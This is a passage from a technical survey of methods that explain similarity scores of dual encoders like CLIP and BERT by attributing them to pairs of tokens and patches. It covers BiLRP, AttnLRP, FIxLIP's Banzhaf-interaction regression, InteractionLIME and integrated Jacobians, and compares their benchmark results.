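The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, the table made by multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another. BiLRP runs LRP once for each embedding component in each encoder and combines the results only at the input. The two encoders need not share weights.

Hessian × Product and integrated Jacobians have the same form. In their primer, Opitz and colleagues likewise describe BiLRP as a product of two Jacobian-like matrices. Eberle and colleagues point out that other first-order methods could go into the same formula, though the result would no longer be a deep Taylor decomposition.

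With h embedding components and n neurons in a layer, the factored version needs 2hn computations for that layer instead of n². The saving shrinks as h grows, and h is large for VGG-16. Eberle and colleagues compared images by the dot product of the activations in layer 31, the last before the classifier. For images of 128 × 128 pixels, that layer has 512 feature maps of 4 × 4, or 8,192 components, so one pair of images would take 16,384 LRP passes. They therefore added a random projection to 100 dimensions, which cuts this to 200 passes, and found the explanations detailed enough.

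The projection changes the model slightly. If the projection matrix has Gaussian entries, the projected dot product typically differs from the original by 10 to 14% of the product of the embeddings' lengths. With γ = 0 in the projection layer, the errors in the pair scores average out over many random projections. Repeating the analysis with a second projection would show which links are stable.

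Eberle and colleagues used a different γ at different depths of VGG-16:

| Layers | γ |
|---|---|
| 2–10 | 0.5 |
| 11–17 | 0.25 |
| 18–24 | 0.1 |
| 25–31 | 0 |

Smoothing is strongest near the input, where the gradient has passed through the most layers. The first layer has a separate rule designed for pixels. The scores are then summed over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 pairs of blocks. The drawings show only some of these pairs as lines, because the program removes small scores. It also caps large scores and can raise the rest to a power. After these changes, the lines do not add up to the similarity, even when the underlying scores do. According to the BiLRP paper, raising scores to a power can also make a contribution invisible if it is spread over many features.

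*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applied the factored formula to several image encoders, including a version of CLIP built on the convolutional network ResNet-50. It compared images with images and used the default settings of Zennit, a software library for LRP.

*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) proposes PAIR-X, another way to use LRP on two images. PAIR-X first matches positions in the images by their middle-layer features. It then uses LRP to score how relevant the matched positions are to the final cosine similarity, and keeps the 20 best matches. Because the matches come from feature similarity and the relevance is first-order, PAIR-X does not divide the model's score among pairs as BiLRP does.

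### What Eberle and colleagues prove

The first proposition in the BiLRP paper is that the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity, a property called conservation. It holds for ReLU networks with zero biases, provided that the propagation rules lose no relevance, which excludes LRP-ε. The proof is short because each pair's score is passed to the layer below in shares that add up to 1.

This result fails when the encoders have biases. In the earlier example, g(x) = x + 1 and h(y) = y + 1, with x = y = 1. If each bias is treated as an extra neuron, each encoder's output of 2 splits into 1 for the input and 1 for the bias, so the outer product has four cells of 1 each. The cell for x and y is the interaction, the two cells that pair an input with a bias are the main effects, and the cell for the two biases is the constant. A program that kept the biases as an extra row and column could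 therefore report the main effects and the constant, which the usual matrix leaves out. In a deep network, it would have to collect the biases of every layer.

The second proposition is that BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product when γ is 0 in every layer. It applies to networks made of ReLU layers and other positively homogeneous layers, such as max-pooling. With γ = 0, the denominators cancel against the activations above them, leaving the chain rule for second derivatives.

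The third proposition supports the Taylor expansion behind the rule. It says that the relevance of a pair has the form

Rⱼⱼ′ = aⱼ aⱼ′ cⱼⱼ′

where the factor cⱼⱼ′ is locally almost constant. At the top of the network, the factor is exactly 1 or 0. Further down, Eberle and colleagues argue, it depends on the activations only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect of any single one.

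They give no bound on the error. The dilution is weaker when a neuron has few inputs. In the example with weights (2, −1) and γ = 0.5, raising the first activation by 10% changes its factor by about 4%. With γ = 0, the factor does not change as long as the neuron stays active. The proposition is therefore approximate in exactly the cases where BiLRP differs from Hessian × Product.

### Changes for transformers

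*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced the failures of gradient × input in transformers to layer normalisation and attention, two operations that are neither linear nor positively homogeneous.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations hardly changes the result, so gradient × input fails as it does with the cosine, and its scores sum to almost zero. Ali and colleagues give the fraction of the relevance that survives as

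1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth survives.

In attention, the output for a token is a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors, Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ. The weights pᵢ also depend on the tokens, because they come from dot products of queries and keys. A softmax then makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Gradient × input counts each token's effect through both its vector and the weights, so the total relevance can grow or shrink.

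Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants during the backward pass. Each operation then becomes linear, and LRP-0 applies. In PyTorch this takes only a few calls to detach(), which stops gradients from flowing through a value, followed by ordinary gradient × input. The model's predictions stay the same.

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, added these rules to BiLRP, along with one for GELU, the smooth activation function in BERT. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method had no rule for GELU. The function multiplies its input x by a gate Φ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 1 it outputs 0.84, but its slope is 1.08, so gradient × input would pass on 29% too much relevance. The new rule assigns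 relevance in proportion to the activation, which is equivalent to holding the gate constant and passes the relevance on unchanged.

Vasileiou and Eberle use LRP-0 for all other layers, so γ plays no part in their version. BiLRP on a transformer is therefore Hessian × Product on a network with fixed attention weights, denominators and gates. Apart from biases, such a network is linear. For a given pair of texts, it has the form of the bilinear model with weight matrices L_a and L_b, and BiLRP returns the terms of its score:

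Aᵢⱼ = aᵢ (L_aᵀL_b)ᵢⱼ bⱼ

These terms are exact for the fixed network. But L_a changes from text to text because the words determine the attention weights, and BiLRP assigns them no relevance for this effect.

Hessian × Product violates conservation. Vasileiou and Eberle found that their rules largely restore it, and they attribute the remaining gap to biases. For a pair of sentences with 768-dimensional embeddings, the backward passes took about two minutes on a GPU with 12 GB of memory.

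### What fixed attention weights leave out

Attribution can miss the effect of a word that acts only through the attention query. Suppose an attention layer reads from two tokens, "dog" and an end marker, and the word "hot" supplies only the query. Before weighting, "dog" contributes 1 to the match with a picture of a sausage, and the end marker contributes 0. With "hot" present, "dog" gets an attention weight of 0.9, so the score is 0.9. Without it, the query is zero, both tokens get a weight of 0.5, and the score falls to 0.5.

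With the attention weights fixed, BiLRP assigns the whole 0.9 to the pair of "dog" and the sausage and nothing to "hot", although deleting "hot" would lower the score by 0.4. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that tokens get no relevance for their role as queries. This omission is smaller in real transformers, because the output usually also includes information from the vector of a word like "hot", and that vector does receive relevance.

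AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. When an attention weight multiplies a value vector, each receives half the relevance. The softmax then passes relevance back to its inputs, the query–key products, by

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

where xᵢ is an input to the softmax and sᵢ the corresponding output. Finally, the query and the key each receive half of what reaches their product. For normalisation, AttnLRP keeps the rule of Ali and colleagues.

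The softmax step does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a hidden bias. In the example, much of the relevance disappears into this bias:

| | "dog" | "hot" | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention weights | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Fall in score if deleted | 0.90 | 0.40 | – |

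AttnLRP credits "hot" with only an eighth of the effect of deleting it, because the softmax is already nearly saturated at 0.9 and its local slope is small. You et al. describe a similar error, which arises when several large softmax inputs are nearly equal and the slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing one of them.

They also show that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3 × 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. BiLRP avoids this problem in the final dot product because it assigns each product to a pair instead of splitting it between the factors. It would still have the problem inside each encoder if it used AttnLRP's rules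 there.

### Which rules work better

The experiments disagree about whether to fix the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues removed the most relevant features first, then the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means that the scores separate important features from unimportant ones more clearly:

| Model and data | Fixed attention weights | AttnLRP |
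|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet, with γ | 6.06 | 6.19 |

You et al. got different results with BERT. On short film reviews, scores computed with fixed attention weights correlated at 0.52 with the effect of deleting each word, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Fixing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the early ones. On the area measure, each method scored better on one of the two datasets.

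These tests all evaluate first-order scores, but they are also relevant to BiLRP, which builds its pair scores from such scores. Holding attention weights fixed seems reasonable for the many sentence encoders that are versions of BERT. For encoders built on larger language models, the LLaMA results are a good reason to try AttnLRP.

Ali and colleagues found that the normalisation rule helped more than the attention rule when they revealed the words of a film review in order of relevance and measured how quickly the model became confident in the right answer. Gradient × input scored 0.847. The score rose to 0.855 with only the attention rule, 0.907 with only the normalisation rule, and 0.908 with both. The attention rule made a larger difference on some other datasets.

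For vision transformers, γ matters most. With fixed attention weights, Achtibat and colleagues' measure rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when they replaced LRP-ε with LRP-γ in the linear layers, a far larger gain than AttnLRP added. They found pronounced gradient noise in vision transformers but did not see it in language models. Vasileiou and Eberle's choice of γ = 0 therefore suits text, but applying BiLRP to CLIP's transformer-based image encoders would probably require a positive γ.

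### BiLRP with newer propagation rules

No published version of BiLRP seems to use AttnLRP's rules. Opitz and colleagues name only Vasileiou and Eberle's version for text, and You and colleagues list BiLRP and AttnLRP as separate extensions of LRP. Combining the two methods should be simple because AttnLRP's rules are linear in the relevance they pass down. A program could run AttnLRP once per embedding component and combine the results by outer products as before. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an AttnLRP-style implementation of LRP that takes a single backward pass with modified local Jacobians, so the number of passes would stay the same.

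Newer work could make such a combination easier to build or more complete. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines propagation rules for the basic operations in a network's computation graph, so a new architecture does not need its own set of layer rules. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encodings, which represent each token's position. In a similarity model, two words might match partly because they have the same position. A matrix that left out this contribution would attribute the match to the words alone or lose part of the score.

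## Masking methods: estimating interactions without gradients

Masking methods hide some of the words and image patches, record how the score changes, and estimate from many such trials which words and patches interact. They need only the score, so the same program can explain encoders of any design. Integrated Jacobians, by contrast, need the network's derivatives, and BiLRP needs a propagation rule for each kind of layer.

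### Tokens and patches as players

The framework comes from game theory. Each token and each patch is a player, and the value of a set of players is the model's score with everything else masked:

ν(M) = f(a_M, b_M)

Here M is the set of visible players, a_M is the image with only the patches in M visible, and b_M is the caption with only the tokens in M visible. Baniecki and colleagues built FIxLIP, their method for image–text models, on this game.

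The masking operator keeps a feature if it belongs to M and otherwise replaces it with a reference value. For a patch, FIxLIP sets the normalised pixel values to zero, which is close to the average colour of the training images. For text, it switches off the hidden tokens in the attention mask, so that no other token can attend to them. The start, end and padding tokens stay as they are. Baniecki and colleagues mention other options, such as deleting the words or substituting an "unknown" token. They also checked that the score of a fully masked pair stays about the same for captions of different lengths.

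### Shapley and Banzhaf interactions

The Shapley interaction, Banzhaf interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices all score a pair of players i and j by averaging their mixed difference over sets T of other visible players. They differ only in how they weight those sets.

The Banzhaf interaction gives every set the same weight, as if a fair coin decided whether each of the other players is visible. The weighted Banzhaf interaction uses a biased coin, which makes each player visible with probability p. The Shapley interaction index instead gives every size of set the same total weight. With n players, the weight of a single set T, as stated in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), is

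|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The difference is large when there are many players. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, each pair has 224 other players, and a fair coin nearly always leaves between 90 and 134 of them visible. The Shapley index gives sets of three players as much total weight as sets of 112, so about a tenth of its average comes from inputs with at least nine tenths of the players hidden. (The Shapley–Taylor index leans even further towards small sets.)

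The two families are closely related. Averaging the weighted Banzhaf interaction over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index, because

∫₀¹ p^|T| (1 − p)^(n − |T| − 2) dp = |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

Choosing Banzhaf interactions therefore means choosing one value of p instead of averaging over all of them.

### Fitting the pair scores

Computing these averages exactly would take a score for every possible mask, and 226 players have 2²²⁶ masks. FIxLIP estimates them by regression. It approximates the game with a simpler one that has a constant, a term for each player and a term for each pair:

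ν̂(M) = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

The sums run over the visible players and the visible pairs. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw random masks in which each token and patch is visible with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the model on each masked pair and record its score.
3. Choose the constant, single terms and pair terms that minimise the average squared difference between ν̂(M) and the recorded scores.

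With enough masks, the fitted pair terms equal the weighted Banzhaf interactions. Each term is an average of the real model's mixed differences, so it describes that model even where the simpler game fits it poorly.

Moeller and colleagues had to assume that CLIP's scores with a reference input are close to zero. FIxLIP doesn't need this assumption because its constant and single terms fit those parts of the score. For the earlier example with embeddings x + 1 and y + 1, it returns a constant of 1, single terms of 1 and 1, and a pair term of 1, which match the four parts of the score exactly.

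Interactions among three players have no term of their own, so the fit has to spread them over the others. For the "hot dog" model, a₁a₂b₁, the best fit has a constant of p³, single terms of −p² and pair terms of p. The table compares this model at p = ½ with one in which "hot" and "dog" each match the sausage separately:

| Term | a₁a₂b₁ | ½a₁b₁ + ½a₂b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ⅛ | 0 |
| Each single player | −¼ | 0 |
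| "hot" and the sausage | ½ | ½ |
| "dog" and the sausage | ½ | ½ |
| "hot" and "dog" | ½ | 0 |
| Total with all players visible | ⅞ | 1 |

Integrated Jacobians give both models the same matrix, but FIxLIP distinguishes them through the pair "hot" and "dog" and the single terms.

FIxLIP's fitted terms add up to ⅞ in this example, but the model's actual score is 1, so they do not satisfy completeness. The regression does not require an exact fit at the original input, which is only one of many masks. Baniecki and colleagues also tested a version with faithful Shapley interactions, an index from *Faith-Shap* that requires an exact fit when all players are visible and when none are.

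### Why p matters

An image with most of its patches missing may be unrecognisable, and a caption reduced to two words may be ambiguous. CLIP was trained on few such inputs, so its scores for them are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs and sentences. Baniecki and colleagues introduced p to control how many of these inputs enter the regression. With 226 players, p = 0.3 leaves about 68 visible on average and p = 0.7 leaves about 158.

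The results support a higher p. Fitting on masks drawn at p = 0.7 and predicting the scores of masks drawn at p = 0.3 gave much more accurate predictions than the reverse.

But p cannot be too high, because estimating a mixed difference requires some masks that hide both players, and these become rare as p rises. At p = ½, 25% of masks hide both players, compared with 9% at p = 0.7 and 1% at p = 0.9.

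Changing p also changes what the pair scores measure. Near p = 1, they measure the effect of removing two tokens from an almost complete input, and near p = 0, the effect of adding two tokens to an almost empty one. In the "hot dog" model, the score for "hot" and the sausage equals p, because they interact only when "dog" is visible. Users should therefore report p with the scores.

### Reusing the encodings

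Ordinary sampling runs both encoders for every score. A dual encoder allows a method that takes less computation, which Baniecki and colleagues call the cross-modal estimator. It draws m masked images and m masked captions, encodes each once, and takes the dot product of every image embedding with every caption embedding. This yields m² scores from 2m encodings. With m = 1,000, 2,000 encodings give a million scores, whereas a cross-encoder would have to process all million pairs.

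FIxLIP gives more masks to the input with more tokens. For an image of 49 patches and a caption of 10 tokens, a budget of 2²¹ scores (about 2.1 million) allows roughly 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions.

This scheme works because each player is shown or hidden independently of the others, so a program can draw the image and text masks separately. But Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible players across both inputs. Baniecki and colleagues write that nobody knows whether those weights can be factored into separate distributions for image and text, so their Shapley version uses ordinary sampling.

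The m² scores are not independent, because many of them share a masked image or a masked caption. Baniecki and colleagues prove that reusing the encodings leaves the estimate of the average squared error unbiased, and they bound its variance. If V is the variance of the squared error for one random mask, then

V / (m_I m_T) ≤ variance of the estimate ≤ V (m_I + m_T) / (m_I m_T)

where m_I and m_T are the numbers of masked images and captions. With 1,000 of each, the million scores are worth between 500 and a million independent ones.

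Splitting the squared error into parts shows where in this range the estimate falls. The part that depends only on the image mask is averaged over just 1,000 images, and the part that depends only on the text mask over just 1,000 captions. Only the remainder benefits from all million combinations. Adding these parts also tightens the lower figure, because it shows that the million scores always give an estimate at least as accurate as 1,000 independent ones would. However, the theorem concerns the error of a given set of coefficients and does not bound the error of an individual pair score.

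On SigLIP-2, an image–text model from Google that resembles CLIP, the cross-modal estimator made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster. The whole procedure became about five times faster, because drawing masks and solving the regression also take time, and Baniecki and colleagues had not optimised those steps. First-order methods for CLIP are still much faster, at about one second per explanation.

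Independence also gives the cross-input terms a simple form. When patch i appears, the image embedding changes by some amount, and when token j appears, so does the caption embedding. The mixed difference of i and j is the dot product of the two changes. Since the image and text masks are independent, averaging the product is the same as multiplying the averages:

eᵢⱼ = Σₖ Bᵢ(gₖ) · Bⱼ(hₖ)

Here Bᵢ(gₖ) is the weighted Banzhaf value of patch i, the average change in embedding component k when that patch appears. For cosine scoring, g and h are the embeddings scaled to length one. A program that kept the embeddings of the masked inputs could therefore compute the cross-input terms without a regression over all pairs. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP have the same structure, with integrated gradients and LRP in place of Banzhaf values.

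### From pair scores to single scores

FIxLIP's terms also determine a first-order attribution. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the weighted Banzhaf value of player i in the fitted game is

score of i = eᵢ + p · Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other players. When player i appears, it always adds its own term eᵢ, but it adds the pair term eᵢⱼ only if player j is visible too, which happens with probability p.

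The formula shows how first-order scores lose the matches. In the identity model, the pairs {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂} each have a pair term of 1. In the swap model, {a₁, b₂} and {a₂, b₁} do. All other terms are zero. At p = ½, the conversion is as follows:

| Player | Partner in the identity model | Partner in the swap model | Single score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, "dog" | b₁ | b₂ | 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ |
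| a₂, "frisbee" | b₂ | b₁ | 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ |
| b₁, dog region | a₁ | a₂ | 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ |
| b₂, frisbee region | a₂ | a₁ | 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ |

Summing a player's pair terms over j discards which partner each term came from, so the four scores are equal in both models. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give these scores. At p = 0.7 every score would be 0.7 instead, and as p approaches 1 the scores approach 1, which is the score Occlusion-1 gives.

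### Too many pairs

The number of pair terms grows with the square of the number of players. The larger base-size CLIP model divides an image into 196 patches, which with 30 text tokens makes 226 players and 25,425 pairs. With a constant and 226 single terms, the regression would have 25,652 unknowns.

Baniecki and colleagues reduce this number in two ways. By default, they compute first-order scores, keep the 72 players with the largest absolute scores, and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. They divide the 72 places between image and text in proportion to their token counts, which here gives 62 patches and 10 words. Alternatively, they keep all the players but fit only the 196 × 30 = 5,880 cross-input pairs.

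Filtering by first-order scores can drop a word whose matches and mismatches cancel, a risk it shares with the Shapley–Taylor index. Fitting only cross-input pairs keeps that word but loses interactions within the caption, such as the one between "hot" and "dog". *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) applies the first-order filter to a classifier with several input types. It selects important features with a gradient-based score, then estimates Shapley interactions only between selected features of different types.

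Another way to reduce the number of players is to merge them. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. BiomedCLIP's tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Random masks therefore often show only part of a word, which makes the input unnatural, and the explanation spreads its scores over meaningless fragments. The paper's method, ParseFIxLIP, masks all the tokens in a group together, so each group is one player. It can group tokens into words or noun phrases, or use a grammatical parser to attach modifiers to the words they modify.

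Grouping tokens by grammar reduced long captions to fewer than 15 units. With the same 50,000 masks, the game fitted to these groups fit the scores of long captions far better than the game fitted to separate tokens, on a measure that penalises extra terms. For two samples, the token version did worse on this measure than predicting the average score.

The benefit was less clear when Rymarski and colleagues tested whether the explanations identify the tokens that raise or lower the score. On short captions, grouping tokens by grammar scored 0.79 and treating them separately scored 0.73, with standard deviations above 0.3. On long captions, treating tokens separately did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that treating tokens separately picks up the model's scattered attention to background noise. If so, a faithful explanation should include that attention, because it is part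 of how the model computes its score.

Grouping also hides how the model uses the words within a group. If "saddle embolus" is a single player, the analysis cannot show whether the model combines the two words or responds to "embolus" alone.

### InteractionLIME

FIxLIP was not the first method to fit a simple model to masked inputs of a dual encoder. Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) had proposed InteractionLIME in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*. It extends LIME, a widely used method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple surrogate model to a network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. InteractionLIME's surrogate is bilinear:

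φ(z_a, z_b) = z_aᵀ W z_b + c

The vectors z_a and z_b contain ones and zeros that mark which patches and tokens are visible. After fitting, the weight matrix W is used as the attribution matrix.

The method's code was not available, so Moeller and colleagues reimplemented the method for CLIP. They made 1,000 masked copies of each image-caption pair, hiding each patch and token with a probability of 30%. They replaced hidden patches with the image's average value and hidden tokens with padding. The fit gave more weight to copies whose embeddings stayed close to those of the original image and caption.

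InteractionLIME's surrogate has no terms for individual features, so main effects have to go into the constant or the pair weights. For the score (x + 1)(y + 1), the four masks give scores of 1, 2, 2 and 4. If the masks are weighted equally, the best bilinear fit has c = 5/3 and W = 7/3, more than double the true interaction of 1. FIxLIP recovers the true value exactly. InteractionLIME is therefore best suited to models whose main effects are small.

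Moeller and colleagues object that InteractionLIME explains the surrogate rather than the original model. This objection applies less to FIxLIP, which also fits a surrogate, because its pair terms equal averages of the real model's mixed differences. InteractionLIME's weights can't be interpreted this way when main effects are present.

They also object that the method needs extensive tuning before the fit converges reliably. This may be partly because they fitted the surrogate with gradient descent. The surrogate is linear in W and c, so a direct least-squares solver could fit it instead, with no learning rate to tune.

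A caption of 10 tokens and an image of 200 patches have 2,000 pair weights but only 1,000 samples to fit them, so many different matrices fit equally well, and a better solver would not change that. The method also gives weaker results for images than for text, and Moeller and colleagues suspect this is because 1,000 samples cover 10 tokens much better than 200 patches. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, and Joukovsky and colleagues' own code might perform differently.

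### Multiplying token and patch embeddings

The method that needs the least computation to produce a table of pair scores uses neither masks nor gradients. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) take each patch's vector after CLIP's last layer, apply the projection that CLIP uses for the whole image, and compute the cosine with the text embedding to get what they call an image–text similarity map. Doing the same with each text token's vector gives a score for every patch–token pair. This takes one run of each encoder and one matrix multiplication.

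For CLIP, the maps are often reversed. Li and colleagues found that background patches match the text better than the object it names, in both transformers and convolutional networks. They traced the problem to the step that combines the patches into a single embedding. The maps stayed reversed when they trained new projections with average pooling in that step, but highlighted the object when they used max pooling. They also propose subtracting the map from 1, which needs no training. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) likewise reports reversed maps, along with many high values at irrelevant positions.

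These maps do not divide up CLIP's score. In the transformer versions, the final patch vectors do not affect the score, so training never directly optimizes them to match the text. Reversing the map may make it look more plausible, but doesn't connect it to the score.

Products of embeddings are more trustworthy when the model builds its embedding from the vectors being multiplied, as Sentence-BERT does by averaging them. For image networks with average or max pooling, *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) uses such products to divide the entire similarity of two images among their regions.

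## How the methods compare in tests

Two methods can give the same pair of words quite different scores, and for a real encoder nobody knows the correct attribution matrix. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks where they know the correct matches in advance. For models like CLIP, they judge accuracy indirectly, for example by measuring how fast the similarity falls when they remove high-scoring patches.

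### Tasks with known matches

In 2020 Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts the matches between two random six-digit sequences. The correct attribution matrix has a 1 for each matching pair and a 0 everywhere else. They trained a small Siamese network to reproduce the count. Each digit enters the network as a list of ten numbers, and the lists for different digits are similar so that the task is not too easy. The trained network's mean squared error was about 0.001.

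They compared four ways of scoring a pair of input numbers:

- saliency, (xᵢx′ⱼ)², which multiplies the two inputs and squares the result
- curvature, the square of the second derivative for the pair
- Hessian × Product
- BiLRP with γ = 0.09

For each method, Eberle and colleagues pooled the scores into a 6 × 6 matrix and measured its cosine similarity with the true matrix. Saliency did poorly because its formula contains nothing about the model. Curvature did barely better. Hessian × Product came much closer but gave negative scores to some pairs that had no effect on the count. BiLRP reduced these errors and came closest of the four. The best γ was small but not zero. Eberle and colleagues could establish this because they knew the true matrix, which someone explaining a real model does not.

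Even the true matrix in this test depends on the reference chosen for each position. If the reference is a random digit instead of an empty slot, two digits match by chance one time in ten, so the mixed difference is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 for a match and −0.1 for a mismatch. A small negative score for two different digits is therefore not always a mistake.

Vasileiou and Eberle built a similar task for transformers in 2024. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences share, including proper nouns, so the correct pairs are the identical nouns. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the ground truth. Multiplying the token embeddings directly gave 0.67, mostly because it linked identical words of every kind. Hessian × Product picked out nouns better but added many negative scores, and scored 0.62.

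Some of BiLRP's remaining error may come from the model, because BERT had not learned the task perfectly. Its predicted counts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true counts on the training pairs and 0.89 on the test pairs. Both experiments are early and use small, purpose-built tasks. They are good evidence that BiLRP's propagation rules improve on plain gradients, but neither includes integrated Jacobians or a masking method.

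Vasileiou and Eberle also tested the methods on ordinary sentence pairs. They added up each token's pair scores, put the tokens back into an empty sentence from the highest total to the lowest, and measured how quickly the sentence's embedding approached the original. BiLRP's order worked best across their models and datasets. This test uses only each token's total, so it can't detect a method that finds the right words but pairs them wrongly.

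### Removing parts of one input

Moeller and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP with image–caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They removed or inserted image patches in order of attribution while keeping the caption intact, then did the same for words with the image intact. The table gives the area under the similarity curve for OpenAI's original model. A good attribution order produces a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

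| Method | Delete patches | Insert patches | Delete words | Insert words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Embedding products, last layer | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Embedding products, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

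For image patches, only integrated Jacobians clearly beat a random order. Interaction-CAM is the same calculation with one integration point and references of zero, so averaging over 50 points and using better references evidently matter a lot in CLIP. For words, InteractionLIME did almost as well as integrated Jacobians. It beat them on a second model, pretrained on the LAION dataset and fine-tuned on COCO, with 4.05 against 4.32 for deletion and 9.89 against 9.26 for insertion.

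Ranking patches takes only one number per patch. Moeller and colleagues could therefore have included a first-order map with the caption held fixed, but they compared only methods that score pairs.

### Pointing at an object

The point game does use individual rows of the matrix. Moeller and colleagues selected a word in the caption that names an object, such as "dog", took its pair scores with all the image patches, and compared them with a box that human annotators drew around the object. They kept only objects that appear once in the picture and have a box larger than one patch, which left about 3,500 image–caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

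Accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box. Energy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside it, and the table gives the median. The figures, in percent, are again for OpenAI's model:

| Method | Accuracy, COCO | Energy, COCO | Accuracy, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 51.4 |
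| Embedding products, hidden layer | 38.1 | 29.8 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| Embedding products, last layer | 21.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 |

Integrated Jacobians did much better than the other methods on both datasets, and they also did better on three other versions of CLIP that Moeller and colleagues had fine-tuned.

### Several objects at once

Baniecki and colleagues designed a harder game to test whether a method can keep several matches apart. They put four ImageNet photographs together in one picture, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and wrote a text that names one, two, three or all four of them. A pair score counts as correct if it is positive between a word and its own photograph, or negative between a word and one of the other photographs. The result is the sum of the correct scores divided by the sum of all scores, ignoring signs. Each figure below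 is an average over 500 inputs for the smaller base-size CLIP:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | .68 | .45 | .33 | .28 |
| Shapley values | .70 | .56 | .46 | .37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | .73 | .88 | .89 | .92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | .83 | .82 | .84 | .86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | .83 | .81 | .83 | .85 |

The first-order methods' scores fall steadily as the text names more objects. If a method uses the same positive map for every word, each photograph it highlights is right for one word and wrong for all the others. With two, three or four objects, even a perfect map would therefore score about 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, and Grad-ECLIP's scores are close to these values. The game illustrates this limit of first-order maps well, but it is a poor measure of how good such a map is at its own task.

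Integrated Jacobians' score of 0.73 with one object is less impressive than it looks next to the 0.25 that Baniecki and colleagues give for a random method. A table of equal positive scores would get 0.25, because a word's own photograph fills a quarter of the picture, but scores with random signs would get about 0.5. A table of equal negative scores would get 0.75, because its sign would be correct for the other three photographs. With four objects, integrated Jacobians score 0.92, which is much better than any of these.

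On the larger base-size CLIP, integrated Jacobians again scored highest with two or more objects. With four objects, they scored .87, compared with .81 for FIxLIP with p = 0.5 and .79 for FIxLIP with Shapley interactions.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) used the same measure to test a way of turning first-order maps, including Grad-ECLIP's, into pair scores. These scores often beat both FIxLIP and the gradient-based second-order method, so the top of the table's ranking is out of date. They also took much less time to compute.

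### Removing parts of both inputs

Integrated Jacobians did badly in another of Baniecki and colleagues' tests, which removes words and patches together. For each k, a search program uses the explanation to choose the k words and patches that should give the highest similarity and the k that should give the lowest. CLIP then scores both sets. A better explanation gives a larger gap between the two scores, summed over all values of k.

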